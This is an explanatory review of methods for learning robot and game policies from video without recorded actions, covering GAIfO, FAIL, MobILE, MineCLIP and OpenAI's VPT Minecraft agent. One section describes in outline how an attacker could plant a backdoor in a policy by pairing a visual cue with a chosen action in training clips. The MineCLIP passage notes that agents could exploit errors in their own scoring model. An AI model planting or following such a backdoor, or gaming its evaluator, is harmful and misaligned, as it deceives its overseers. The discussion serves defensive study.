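# Learning to act from video without recorded actions: methods, and the risk of copying unwanted behaviour

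## Demonstrations without recorded actions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. The usual methods need a record of the situation at each moment and of what the demonstrator did in it. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* that a person who guides a robot arm through a task by hand supplies both, because the robot can log its joint angles and torques as the arm moves. Ordinary video supplies only the situation. For example, a cooking clip shows a hand tilting a pan but does not record the muscle commands behind the movement.

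This matters partly because demonstrations with recorded actions are hard to collect. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes robot demonstrations as costly, constrained by safety, and tied to one body, one set of sensors and one control frequency. There is far more footage of people. GR-2, one of the robot models the paper lists, used 38 million clips of such footage.

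### The term that video leaves out

A state, s, is the complete situation at one moment. An observation, o, is the part of the state that reaches the learner, usually a camera image. An action, a, is a command that the learner or demonstrator issues. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as its running example. In this game, the observation is one frame, or several consecutive frames to show movement, and the action is one of a fixed set of commands that steer the figure on the screen. The learner chooses an action using a policy, π(a | o), which gives each available action a probability based on the observation. A demonstration with recorded actions is a sequence (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on, while one without them is only o₁, o₂ and so on.

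With recorded actions, the simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrator's action as the right answer to a prediction exercise. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a small drone that learned to follow forest trails. The training images came from cameras on a human hiker, and each image carried a label for the direction in which the hiker walked. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

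L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)

An image adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave a probability of 0.9 to the direction the hiker took, and 2.3 if it gave that direction only 0.1. Each training step shifts probability towards the recorded choices.

Without action labels, the images oₜ remain and the policy still produces a probability for every direction, but aₜ has no value, so there is no way to tell which of those probabilities should rise. Robot training usually loses a second input too. In the version of the loss that Feng and colleagues give, the policy also depends on the robot's joint and gripper readings, which have no counterpart in human video.

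Even with action labels, behavioural cloning is brittle. A small error carries the learner into a situation that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Observation* that ample demonstrations can fix this but are expensive to collect. That expense explains much of the interest in learning from video.

### What a pair of frames cannot settle

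One way to recover the missing actions is to infer each one from the frames before and after it. This is sometimes impossible in principle, as a very small example shows.

Picture a robot on a grid of square cells with four commands: up, down, left and right. A command that would drive it into a wall leaves it where it is. The robot stands in the top-left corner, and in the next frame it is still there. Both "up" and "left" fit. How likely each one is depends on the demonstrator's habits, through a formula that Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) set out in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*. In a grid, where the actions are countable, it reads:

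P(a | s, s′) = T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b T(s′ | s, b) π(b | s)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose that when the robot is in the corner, one demonstrator presses up 60 per cent of the time, left 20 per cent, and right and down 10 per cent each. If two consecutive frames show the robot staying there, the probability that the demonstrator pressed up is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. For a second demonstrator with the figures for up and left exchanged, it is 0.25. With either demonstrator, the robot stays in the corner 80 per cent of the time and moves right or down 10 per cent of the time each, so their videos are statistically identical and more footage cannot distinguish them. If the robot moves one cell to the right, only one command fits, so the action is certain.

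In this grid, a wrong guess is harmless because either command reproduces the video. It could cause harm if the two commands carried different penalties, or if someone opened a door in the upper wall. Real machines have the same problem on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues mention robot hands with more joints than a task requires, where countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose.

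They also worked out how much imitation loses. Write D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two probability distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If demonstrator and imitator share the same dynamics, then

D(actions given transitions) = D(state–action pairs) − D(state transitions)

The left-hand side is the mismatch that remains after the imitator has reproduced every transition in the video. Because it cannot be negative, an imitator that matches the demonstrator's actions in every state also matches the transitions, but one that matches the transitions may not match the actions. The left-hand side is zero if only one action can produce each transition, which Yang and colleagues think is not the case in most real tasks.

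*On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It starts from the equations of motion of a jointed robot, in which a given position, velocity and acceleration determine the torque at each joint. It then proves that the loss from not having recorded actions approaches zero for robots that move without randomness, and stays small when the randomness is bounded. This result conflicts less with the previous one than the tone of the papers suggests, because much of the difference lies in what counts as the state. Full joint positions and velocities determine the torque in a way that the visible pose of a hand does not, and a camera rarely captures all of them. The proof also requires the demonstrator and imitator to have the same dynamics, which they don't when robots are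 trained on footage of people.

This second difficulty is the embodiment gap, the difference in body, viewpoint and controls between the demonstrator and the machine that imitates. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that learns to navigate from a walking person. The robot can copy the person's route but not their leg movements. If the person steps over a kerb, the robot may have no action that produces the same next state, and even a perfect record of the person's muscle commands would not help.

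### Five ways round the missing labels

Researchers have tried five main ways of training a policy from such footage.

- The learner can practise by trial and error until the states it passes through resemble the demonstrator's, with the degree of resemblance serving as its reward.
- An inverse dynamics model, trained on a separate set of recordings that do contain actions, can infer the real action between two frames and supply it as a pseudo-label, which is how OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT learned from online video.
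- A model can invent its own code for the change between two frames, a latent action, and leave the translation into real commands for later.
- A world model can predict how the video should continue if the task goes well, after which another component finds actions that bring the predicted frames about.
- Software can track the demonstrator's hands or body and convert the motion into commands for the robot's joints.

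All of these substitutes for recorded actions need something besides video to link them to real commands: practice, a labelled sample or knowledge of the robot's geometry. In *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) define the problem as whether video combined with a robot dataset that includes actions yields a better policy than the robot data alone. The substitutes also have weaknesses. Latent actions may encode visual detail that is useless for control, according to *FloMo* (2026), a paper on predicting three-dimensional motion for robots. Converting human motion requires heavy preprocessing of every video and has a high failure rate, according to *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026). McCarthy and colleagues surveyed the various substitutes and found no work that compared them comprehensively.

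The name "imitation from observation" comes from Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017). In their paper, *Imitation from Observation*, robots learned chores such as sweeping and ladling almonds from videos of a person. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) adopted the term in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* and credited the earlier paper. The problem is older than the name, and the 2019 survey traces it to robot studies from 2002. Other papers use "learning from observation" or "state-only imitation learning" for much the same thing.

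Surveys divide the field differently. In 2019 Torabi and colleagues separated perception from control, then sorted the control methods by whether the learner models how actions and states are connected. The model-based methods include inverse dynamics models and early latent actions. The model-free ones either train a classifier to tell the imitator's states from the demonstrator's or derive a hand-designed reward from the demonstration. By 2025 Burnwal and colleagues found that newer algorithms no longer fitted this scheme, since some combine forward and inverse models and others join an inverse model to a classifier. Their four classes are supervised prediction, choosing goal states from the demonstration and reaching them, reward design, and matching the distribution of states. They also consider who the expert is and the camera's viewpoint. McCarthy and colleagues sort methods by which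 part of the robot's learning system benefits from video: its policy, its model of the world, its reward function, or its estimate of future reward. The 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues, which concentrates on vision-language-action models (robot policies that take images and an instruction), gives neither trial-and-error matching nor pseudo-labelling its own class.

### Copying an act or inferring its goal

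This leaves open what the learner should take from a demonstration, the movement or only the result. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* recounts a well-known experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult bend over and switch on a light panel with her forehead. When her hands had been free on the table, the infants copied the movement. When she had wrapped herself in a cloth that covered her hands, they used their own hands to switch on the light. Gergely, Bekkering and Király, who ran the experiment, concluded that infants reason about goals and constraints, and so understood that the adult with covered hands used her head because she had to.

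Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) disagree. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the same two situations and obtained the opposite pattern, which points to distraction rather than reasoning. With machines too, an observer who sees only the imitation cannot easily tell whether the learner inferred a goal.

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions, so it would reproduce the use of the forehead. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function that explains the demonstrations and then trains a policy to earn that reward, so the learner may reach the goal by other means or do better than its teacher. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed this without action labels in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They ranked mediocre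 demonstrations from worse to better and trained a reward model to reproduce the ranking. The resulting policies clearly outperformed the demonstrations at every stage of two of their three simulated locomotion tasks. But the ranking is extra information that someone has to provide. Without such help, the inference is poorly constrained because, as Burnwal and colleagues note, many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who rolls through a stop sign might be in a hurry or might not have seen the sign. A learner that concludes the driver was in a hurry has inferred a goal but still acquired the bad habit.

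### How unwanted behaviour gets in

McCarthy and colleagues point out that raw video lacks reward labels as well as actions. Such labels could indicate whether the behaviour in a clip was good. Without them, a learner has no built-in signal that a clip shows behaviour it should not copy, and it can pick up unwanted behaviour in three ways.

Unwanted behaviour may simply be common in the footage. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) identifies no direct harm from its Minecraft models but predicts that wider use of the method would raise the problem of "emulating inappropriate behavior" from internet data. This problem follows from the cloning loss. Suppose 30 in 100 drivers roll past the stop line at a quiet junction. The policy with the lowest loss gives rolling a probability of 0.3 there. If 60 in 100 roll, and the machine always takes its most probable action, it will roll every time, even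 though no one intended this and no component has failed.

An attacker who can add or alter clips may also deliberately pair an unusual cue, such as a particular sticker, with an action they choose. The policy with the lowest loss then behaves normally without the cue and takes the attacker's chosen action when the cue appears. This is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the cue.

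A trainer may also deliberately collect footage of a harmful act in order to teach it. The need for recorded actions used to be a modest obstacle, since somebody had to perform the act on equipment that logged the controls. Methods that learn from plain video reduce that obstacle, though how much depends on what else they need.

These cases call for different defences. Removing bad clips should reduce misconduct that is merely common in the footage. It catches planted clips only if the person cleaning the data knows what to look for, and it is no defence against a trainer who chose the footage deliberately. Burnwal and colleagues list safe imitation, which puts safety constraints ahead of fidelity to the expert, as an open problem. They also observe that most studies judge an imitator by its total reward at the end of an episode. Two policies can earn the same total while behaving quite differently,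 so a high total is weak evidence that the learner has not picked up unwanted behaviour.

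## Matching the states an expert visits: GAIfO, FAIL and MobILE

Trial-and-error matching, the first of the five ways to handle missing action labels, trains the learner to reach states similar to the demonstrator's without inferring the demonstrator's actions. The hard part is judging how similar the states are. An earlier method, time-contrastive networks, rewarded the learner for being close to the demonstrator's state at the same moment. This only works if every demonstration reaches each stage of the task at the same time.

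### GAIfO: a classifier supplies the reward

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, removed that requirement by training a neural network to produce the reward. Their algorithm, GAIfO, adapts an older one called GAIL, but compares pairs of consecutive states, (s, s′), instead of state-action pairs. A pair carries information that a single state may lack. For example, two people running round a track in opposite directions pass through the same positions, but in a different order.

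Training starts with two networks whose parameters are random, a policy and a discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program stores every pair (s, s′) that results.
2. The discriminator, D, gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards 1 for the learner's pairs and towards 0 for the expert's.
3. Each of the learner's pairs earns a reward of −log D(s, s′), which is large if the discriminator mistakes the pair for one of the expert's.
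4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more of this reward.

Suppose a transition makes up 3 per cent of the learner's pairs and 1 per cent of the expert's. The best possible discriminator gives it 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75, so the reward is 0.29. If the percentages are swapped, the discriminator gives it 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The policy therefore earns more reward by making the transitions that the expert makes more often than it does. Once the percentages match for every transition, D is always 0.5 and all transitions earn the same reward, so the policy can't gain by changing.

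The whole procedure looks for a policy π that solves

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, s′)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

The learner's transitions have distribution ρ_π, and the expert's have distribution ρ_E. With the best discriminator, the expression equals 2 JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The expression does not include actions, so in the grid example GAIfO would accept either "up" or "left" in the corner.

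Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum, hopping and walking. When the demonstrations consisted of exact simulator states, it did about as well as GAIL, which also had the expert's actions. Behavioral Cloning from Observation, which infers the missing actions and then clones them, did well at balancing a double pendulum but badly at swinging a pendulum up, where a few wrong actions spoil the attempt. With images instead of exact states, GAIfO fell short of the expert but matched a policy trained on the same kind of images with the true reward, so the shortfall probably comes from what the images leave out. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a single score for a whole pair of images also discards much of the detail. Some later variants score patches of the image separately.

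### FAIL: one policy for each time step

Torabi and colleagues prove that their objective leads to the right distribution of transitions, but they give no limit on how much practice this takes. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) give one for a different algorithm, FAIL, in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*. For a task of H steps, FAIL trains H policies in order, one for each step. To train the policy for step h, it runs the policies for the earlier steps, takes one action at random and records the next observation. After many attempts, it chooses the policy for step h that brings the observations at step h + 1 closest to the expert's at that step.

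If the learner takes random actions, it can use one batch of attempts to score every candidate policy. If there are K actions and a candidate would have chosen the recorded action with probability p, the resulting observation has weight Kp. For example, with five actions and p = 0.6, the observation counts three times.

FAIL measures closeness with an integral probability metric:

d(P, Q) = max over f in F of (E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)])

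Each function f turns an observation into a number, and the metric is the largest difference in average value between the two distributions over all functions in the set F. If the only function in F returned the height of a robot's hand, two distributions with the same average height would count as identical. A larger F can detect more differences, but F can also be too large. Two camera images are almost never exactly alike, so if F included functions that can give any value to any image, it would separate even two batches from the same policy. Sun and colleagues prove that such an F makes efficient learning impossible.

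FAIL's guarantee assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's and that F includes the function giving the expert's expected future cost. With high probability, FAIL's cost then exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε plus a residual. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to H, K and 1/ε², and does not depend on how many different images the camera could produce. The residual depends on the choice of F, and more practice does not remove it. It is zero in some special cases, such as when the dynamics and the expert's behaviour vary smoothly with the observation.

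Sun and colleagues also constructed a case that shows how much a demonstration can reduce the practice a learner needs. A maze with 20 levels and two branches at every fork, for example, has about a million positions. Without a demonstration, a learner might have to try hundreds of thousands of routes to find the best end point. With one recording of the positions along the right route, it needs at most 19 attempts, because it can try one branch at each fork and switch to the other if the next position doesn't match.

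Sun and colleagues tested FAIL with 6, 12 or 25 demonstrations and one million practice samples. They compared it with a version of GAIL that does not use actions and matches the average distribution of states over a whole attempt. FAIL did better in every configuration of a 50-step task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, and clearly better on two reaching tasks that rewarded only success. On a 100-step swimming task, the GAIL version did better in some configurations. Sun and colleagues think this is because FAIL must learn a separate policy for every step, so longer tasks need more samples.

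### MobILE: exploring where the model is unsure

Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021), in *MobILE*, returned to a single policy and made better use of past practice. Their learner fits a world model to its own log of states, actions and next states, then does the matching inside that model:

min over π, max over f: E_model,π[f(s) − b(s, a)] − E_expert[f(s)]

The new term, b, is a bonus for actions whose outcome the model cannot predict reliably. In practice, it comes from the disagreement between two networks trained on the same log. Where the model is reliable, the bonus is close to zero and the policy has to match the expert. Elsewhere, the bonus cancels the penalty for departing from the expert, so the policy tries the unfamiliar action. Training on the result improves the model, and the bonus shrinks. Researchers call this optimism because the learner treats untested actions as if they might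 turn out well.

For a world with S states and A actions, T rounds of practice and N expert samples, the best policy that MobILE finds falls short of the expert by at most the order of

H³S√A / √T + H√(ln|F| / N)

Quadrupling the amount of practice halves the first term, and quadrupling the expert samples halves the second, so more video cannot make up for too little practice. The guarantee assumes that the set of possible models contains the true dynamics, that the learner's estimate of the model's error is never too low, and that F contains the true cost.

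It also assumes that the cost depends only on states, because footage can't distinguish between actions that lead to the same states. A robot arm that matched the expert's poses would therefore count as a perfect imitator even if it strained its motors.

The table shows MobILE's scores on five simulated tasks as a multiple of the expert's, with the standard deviation. Scores above 1 are possible because Kidambi and colleagues stopped training each expert at a set level.

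| Task | Demonstrations | Score | Demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 1.07 ± 0.15 | 10 | 1.14 ± 0 |
| Reacher | 10 | 1.01 ± 0.05 | 20 | 0.997 ± 0.055 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 1.54 ± 1.1 | 40 | 1.25 ± 0.15 |
| Hopper | 10 | 1.11 ± 0.064 | 40 | 1.16 ± 0.03 |
| Walker | 10 | 0.975 ± 0.12 | 50 | 0.94 ± 0.038 |

Extra demonstrations mostly made the results more consistent. With the same amount of practice, MobILE outperformed GAIfO and Behavioral Cloning from Observation. Without the bonus, MobILE learned slowly or never matched the expert. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which had the recorded actions, did about as well as MobILE on these tasks but struggled when Kidambi and colleagues added random disturbances to a cartpole task.

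### Why practice is unavoidable

All three algorithms need practice, and Kidambi and colleagues prove that any algorithm of this kind must. Their proof frames a row of slot machines as an imitation task. The learner pulls one of A levers, and the next state is a number that varies randomly around that lever's average. The expert always pulls the lever with the highest average. Unlimited footage reveals this average exactly, but not which lever produces it, so the learner has to try them. Over T attempts, the learner's total shortfall relative to the expert is at least of the order √(AT). Getting within ε of the expert on an average attempt therefore takes at least on the order of A/ε² attempts.

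With recorded actions, behavioural cloning needs no practice, and the number of demonstrations it requires grows only with the logarithm of A. Going from 32 levers to 1,024 doubles the logarithm but multiplies A by 32. Kidambi and colleagues call this difference an exponential gap. It concerns the number of actions rather than the length of the task, and it compares the practice needed without recorded actions with the demonstrations needed with them. The gap is a worst case because pulling one lever reveals nothing about the rest. If a modest number of features predicts the effects of all the actions, MobILE's bound depends on the number of features instead of A.

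In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) prove a similar result for learners that receive only features of the expert's behaviour. These features are measurements that may leave out the action, so demonstrations that show only states are a special case. Moulin and colleagues conclude that learning offline, without any practice, is impossible in this setting even with unlimited expert data.

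Their proof needs only two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. For example, suppose every run starts in the good state and has a 1 in 10 chance of ending after each step, when a new run begins. The learner has ten buttons. In the bad state, every button leads back to the good state with probability 1/9. In the good state, nine of the buttons lead to the bad state with probability 1/9, but one special button does so with probability 1/18. The expert always presses the special button.

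Let g be the share of steps that the expert spends in the good state. Over many runs, moves out of this state must balance moves into it. The chance of going from good to bad is 0.9 × 1/18, or 0.05. The chance of going from bad to good, counting restarts, is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1, or 0.2. Then

0.05g = 0.2(1 − g), so g = 0.8

For someone who presses only ordinary buttons, the first figure is 0.1 and g is 2/3.

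From endless footage, the learner can work out that the good state is worth staying in and that 80 per cent is achievable. But the footage would have the same statistics if a different button were the special one. Without practice, the learner can only guess which button to press, and it will be wrong nine times out of ten. To find the special button by practising, it must press each one often enough to tell a probability of 1/9 from one of 1/18. This takes longer the closer the two probabilities are, and again the practice needed to come within ε of the expert grows at least as fast as A/ε².

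Moulin and colleagues show that even with unlimited practice, the learner still needs on the order of 1/ε² expert samples, while cloning a deterministic expert from recorded actions takes on the order of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 when ε is 0.01. It needs more because it has to infer from the footage which state is the good one, and the expert may spend only slightly more than half its time there.

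### How pretraining on video gets round the proofs

Systems pretrained on plain video work in practice because they also use something that these proofs rule out, often a log of someone else's practice with the actions recorded. In the ten-button example, a long enough log that covers every button would identify the special one without the learner having to press any.

Inferring actions from pairs of frames is also ambiguous, as in the grid example, unless only one action fits each transition. Computer interfaces often come close to meeting this condition, since moving the mouse left moves the pointer left. The ten-button world is far from meeting it. If an inverse dynamics model trained on random presses there is given two frames in which the run stays in the good state, it assigns the special button a probability of 10.6 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent of a blind guess. Cloning those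 pseudo-labels would produce a poor policy, even though the log of random presses contains enough information to find the right button.

### MineCLIP: a reward from narrated video

GAIfO, FAIL and MobILE all need an expert to perform the same task that the learner is practising. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) used online video more loosely in *MINEDOJO*. MineDojo is a collection of thousands of tasks in the game Minecraft, together with a database that includes more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos. The videos total 33 years and have 2.2 billion words of transcript.

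Fan and colleagues used them to train MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a 16-frame clip fits a text. It learns this from what players say during the clip. When an agent practises a task, MineCLIP compares the agent's recent frames with a written description of the goal, and the score serves as the reward. The agent still has to learn which keys to press by reinforcement learning.

The results varied widely between tasks. Agents trained with the better of two versions of MineCLIP hunted a cow successfully in 83.5 per cent of attempts, against 48.3 per cent for agents trained with a carefully hand-written reward. For milking a cow, the figures were 64.5 and 62.8 per cent. The hand-written reward was much better for shearing sheep, at 52.3 against 12.1 per cent. Agents rewarded only for success almost never completed any of these three tasks. On four tasks without a simple test of success,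 such as digging a hole, the MineCLIP agents scored between 33 and 98 per cent. However, Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to measure success on these four tasks, so an agent that had learned to exploit its errors would have scored well too. They report good agreement between MineCLIP and human judges on the tasks where they compared the two.

A reward learned from scraped video can also reflect whatever else the videos contain. Fan and colleagues took steps to filter toxic and low-quality material out of their database. Kidambi and colleagues warn more broadly that imitating a bad actor's policy will continue its harmful influence, and they call for thorough vetting of any expert.

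Matching states does not by itself prevent a learner from copying unwanted behaviour. At the junction where 30 in 100 drivers roll past the stop line, a GAIfO learner that always stopped would get a very high reward for starting to roll, because the discriminator would label rolling as typical of the expert. The reward would stop favouring rolling only when the learner rolled as often as the drivers in the footage.

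### What trial and error costs on a physical machine

Torabi, Sun, Kidambi and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, where practice is fast and a fall does no damage. The same amount of practice would take much longer on a physical robot. If each of FAIL's million samples is one time step, they amount to 20,000 attempts at one simple 50-step task. A robot carrying out 20 commands a second would be moving for about 14 hours. If someone needed ten seconds to put the objects back after each attempt, that would add another 56 hours.

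*DEALIO* (2021), which builds on GAIfO, describes GAIfO's sample complexity (the amount of practice it needs) as high. Burnwal and colleagues trace a main limitation of such methods to their reliance on on-policy samples, which are transitions produced by the current version of the policy. Each update to the policy makes the earlier data out of date. MobILE can still use its old data because it fits a model to it, but its bonus steers the learner towards actions whose results the model cannot predict. On a real robot arm or car, some of those actions could be dangerous.

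The simulations also had no embodiment gap, because expert and learner controlled the same simulated body. Burnwal and colleagues describe a variant of GAIfO that partly addresses such a gap by picking out the expert transitions the learner can achieve and imitating only those.

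## Labelling video with inferred actions: OpenAI's Minecraft agent

Pseudo-labelling uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions missing from video, so that a policy can learn by ordinary behavioural cloning. Torabi and colleagues set out a general method for this in 2018. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes how OpenAI applied the idea in 2022 to 70,000 hours of online Minecraft footage. This was the first promising result for pseudo-labels on noisy web video at such a scale.

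### The forerunner: Behavioral Cloning from Observation

Behavioral Cloning from Observation, or BCO, begins before the learner has any demonstration. The learner takes random actions and logs each one together with the states before and after it. It then fits an inverse dynamics model to this log, choosing the parameters θ that make the logged actions as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: Πᵢ p(aᵢ | sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁; θ)

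Once demonstrations are available, the model labels each transition with the action it assigns the highest probability, and the learner learns to imitate the labelled demonstrations. The model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner's body. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, it uses the arm's position but not the target's, so the same model works wherever the target is.

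The random phase took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole and 500,000 for making a simulated ant run. Torabi and colleagues compared BCO with two methods that had the expert's actions but also needed practice after the demonstration. Those methods needed at least 40 times as many steps to reach BCO's score. BCO matched the expert at balancing the pole and came close to GAIL on the ant. It did worse than the other methods at driving a car up a hill, possibly because random actions usually leave the car near the bottom.

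A second version, BCO(α), lets the cloned policy act, adds its actions to the log, refits the inverse model and labels the demonstrations again. This improved the scores but required more practice. According to *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020), the inverse model tends to get worse when the early policies perform poorly and fill the log with misleading actions.

The random phase is impractical in Minecraft. A player who already faces a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive time steps, or three seconds, to collect one log. A policy that presses the button at random half the time would succeed about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or one in a billion billion. Its recorded data would almost certainly never include a felled tree, so the inverse model could not learn what felling one looks like. BCO(α) has a milder form of this problem, because its inverse model gets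 better at inferring the actions in a piece of footage only after the policy has done something similar.

OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft. Human players reach most of the relevant situations without any training, so the researchers could fit the inverse model once and leave it fixed.

### From recorded play to labelled video

OpenAI recruited contractors on a freelancing site and gave them a modified version of the game that recorded the screen, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. At first, it told them only to play as they normally would. OpenAI trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

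The model takes 128 consecutive frames (6.4 seconds of play) and outputs an action for each one. It has little later video to use for frames near the end of a clip, so the researchers moved the window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the middle 64 labels. This meant that nearly every label drew on at least 1.6 seconds of video on each side.

The model got 90.6 per cent of key presses right on contractor recordings held out of training. Its predictions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movements (R² = 0.97). The held-out recordings came from the same software as the training data. Nobody could measure accuracy on the web videos because the true actions are unknown, so the main evidence that the labels were good enough is how well the resulting policy plays.

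OpenAI searched for videos using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and rejected those with words such as "playstation" or "timelapse" in their titles or descriptions, which left about 270,000 hours. Five crowd workers then sorted 8,800 still images by whether they showed the game's survival mode and whether anything covered the picture. A classifier trained on their answers cut the collection to about 70,000 hours.

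The inverse model labelled this footage, and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the labels:

minimise over θ: Σₜ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ; θ), with each aₜ sampled from p_IDM(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

This is the behavioural cloning loss with inferred actions in place of recorded ones. The inverse model receives observations up to T, the end of the clip, while the policy receives them only up to the present moment, t, because future frames are not available during play. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The policy did not have to play the game during this stage.

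### How well the agent played

Minecraft players need a crafting table early on. To make one, they chop logs, turn them into planks and assemble the planks in a menu, which takes a skilled person about 50 seconds and 970 actions. The cloned policy made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself.

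OpenAI then continued the cloning on narrower sets of footage. After training on about 3,000 hours of video showing the first minutes of a new game, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but learned no new skills. After training on about 420 hours of contractors building houses, with the real actions recorded, it made 213 times as many and began making wooden and stone tools. At 213 times the earlier rate, the policy would make about 40 tables an hour, several times what the contractors made in ordinary play. The increase therefore reflects how readily the policy crafts tables more than how well it plays.

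Training on more video improved the policies. Without fine-tuning, they began to make crafting tables only after training on more than 5,000 hours of play, over twice as much as the inverse model had. They made stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours and then on the house-building data. However, OpenAI used a 71-million-parameter network for every point in this comparison except the last, which came from the full-sized policy, so the final jump combines the effects of more video and a larger network. Each result also came from a single training run.

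The hardest test was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. OpenAI added reinforcement learning for this test, with a reward for each item on the way. A wooden pickaxe was worth 1 point, an iron one 4 and a diamond one 8. The loss also penalised the policy for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without this penalty, the agent learned to obtain only four early items, probably because it lost other skills before they had earned any reward.

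An agent that started from random parameters never learned to collect logs reliably. The best agent started from the version trained on the opening minutes of games. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which this agent and the contractors obtained each item.

| Item | Agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80 | 57 |
| Diamonds | almost 20 | 15 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5 | 12 |

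The agent was at least as good as people at finding diamonds but much worse at turning them into a pickaxe. Contractors who found diamonds went on to make the pickaxe about four times in five, compared with about one time in eight for the agent. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) later ran the released agent for *Interpretability in Action* and obtained similar figures of about 80, 20 and 2 per cent.

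Training on the footage gave the agent a starting policy that reached rewards often enough for reinforcement learning to work. The agent still had to practise for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 233,000 hours of game time, more than three times the length of the footage.

### How much recorded play the labels require

The 1,962 hours of recordings were enough to label about 36 times as much video, and far fewer might have been enough. OpenAI trained several inverse models on different amounts of recorded play, had each one label the videos of early play, and cloned a new policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the inverse model had trained on at least 10 hours of recordings, and they began making crafting tables when it had trained on 50. Beyond 100 hours, the policies improved little or not at all, even though the labels kept getting more accurate.

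The paper's conclusion gives a figure of $2,000, which is the cost of 100 hours at the contractors' rate of $20 an hour. This is an estimate of what would have been enough. OpenAI spent about $40,000 on recordings for the inverse model it used and about $8,000 on the house-building set. All the recorded play behind the paper's results cost about $90,000, and contractors' pay over the whole project came to about $160,000. None of these sums includes computing costs.

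The estimate is also based on the opening minutes of the game. Players use furnaces later and less often, so 100 hours of recordings might contain too few examples to label such actions well. OpenAI still thought it could probably have achieved most of its results, including the diamond pickaxe, with this smaller dataset. Even at $40,000, labelling cost far less than the $1.4 million needed to record 70,000 hours of play at the same rate.

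OpenAI presented the agent as a step towards general computer-using agents, and the makers of FDM-1 later applied the same approach to screen recordings. Other researchers have used it for driving and for artificially generated videos of robots.

### Why a past action is easier to infer than the next one

A cloned policy has to predict a player's next action from what has happened so far, which requires inferring the player's intentions. The inverse model also uses the frames that follow, so it can identify the action without inferring why the player took it. For example, if the view swings to the left, the player moved the mouse left. In OpenAI's comparison, the inverse model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings.

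The inverse model's advantage in sample efficiency is not obvious, because it takes in twice as much as a policy that receives one state, and more inputs usually require more data. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) attribute the advantage to the rule that connects transitions to actions, which is often simpler and less random than the expert's policy.

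A maze illustrates the first property. Suppose the agent's position is a pair of coordinates and the expert never walks into a wall. Subtracting the old position from the new one then gives the action: (1, 0) means right, (−1, 0) means left, and so on. A linear classifier, one of the simplest models in machine learning, can represent this rule for a maze of any size. The expert's policy has no such simple rule, because the right direction at each junction depends on the layout of the whole maze. In the experiments, the linear inverse model reached perfect accuracy once it had enough examples, while a linear policy never did. The gap between the inverse model and a larger cloned policy widened as the mazes grew. Moving the goal between attempts changes the expert's route but not the rule for inferring actions.

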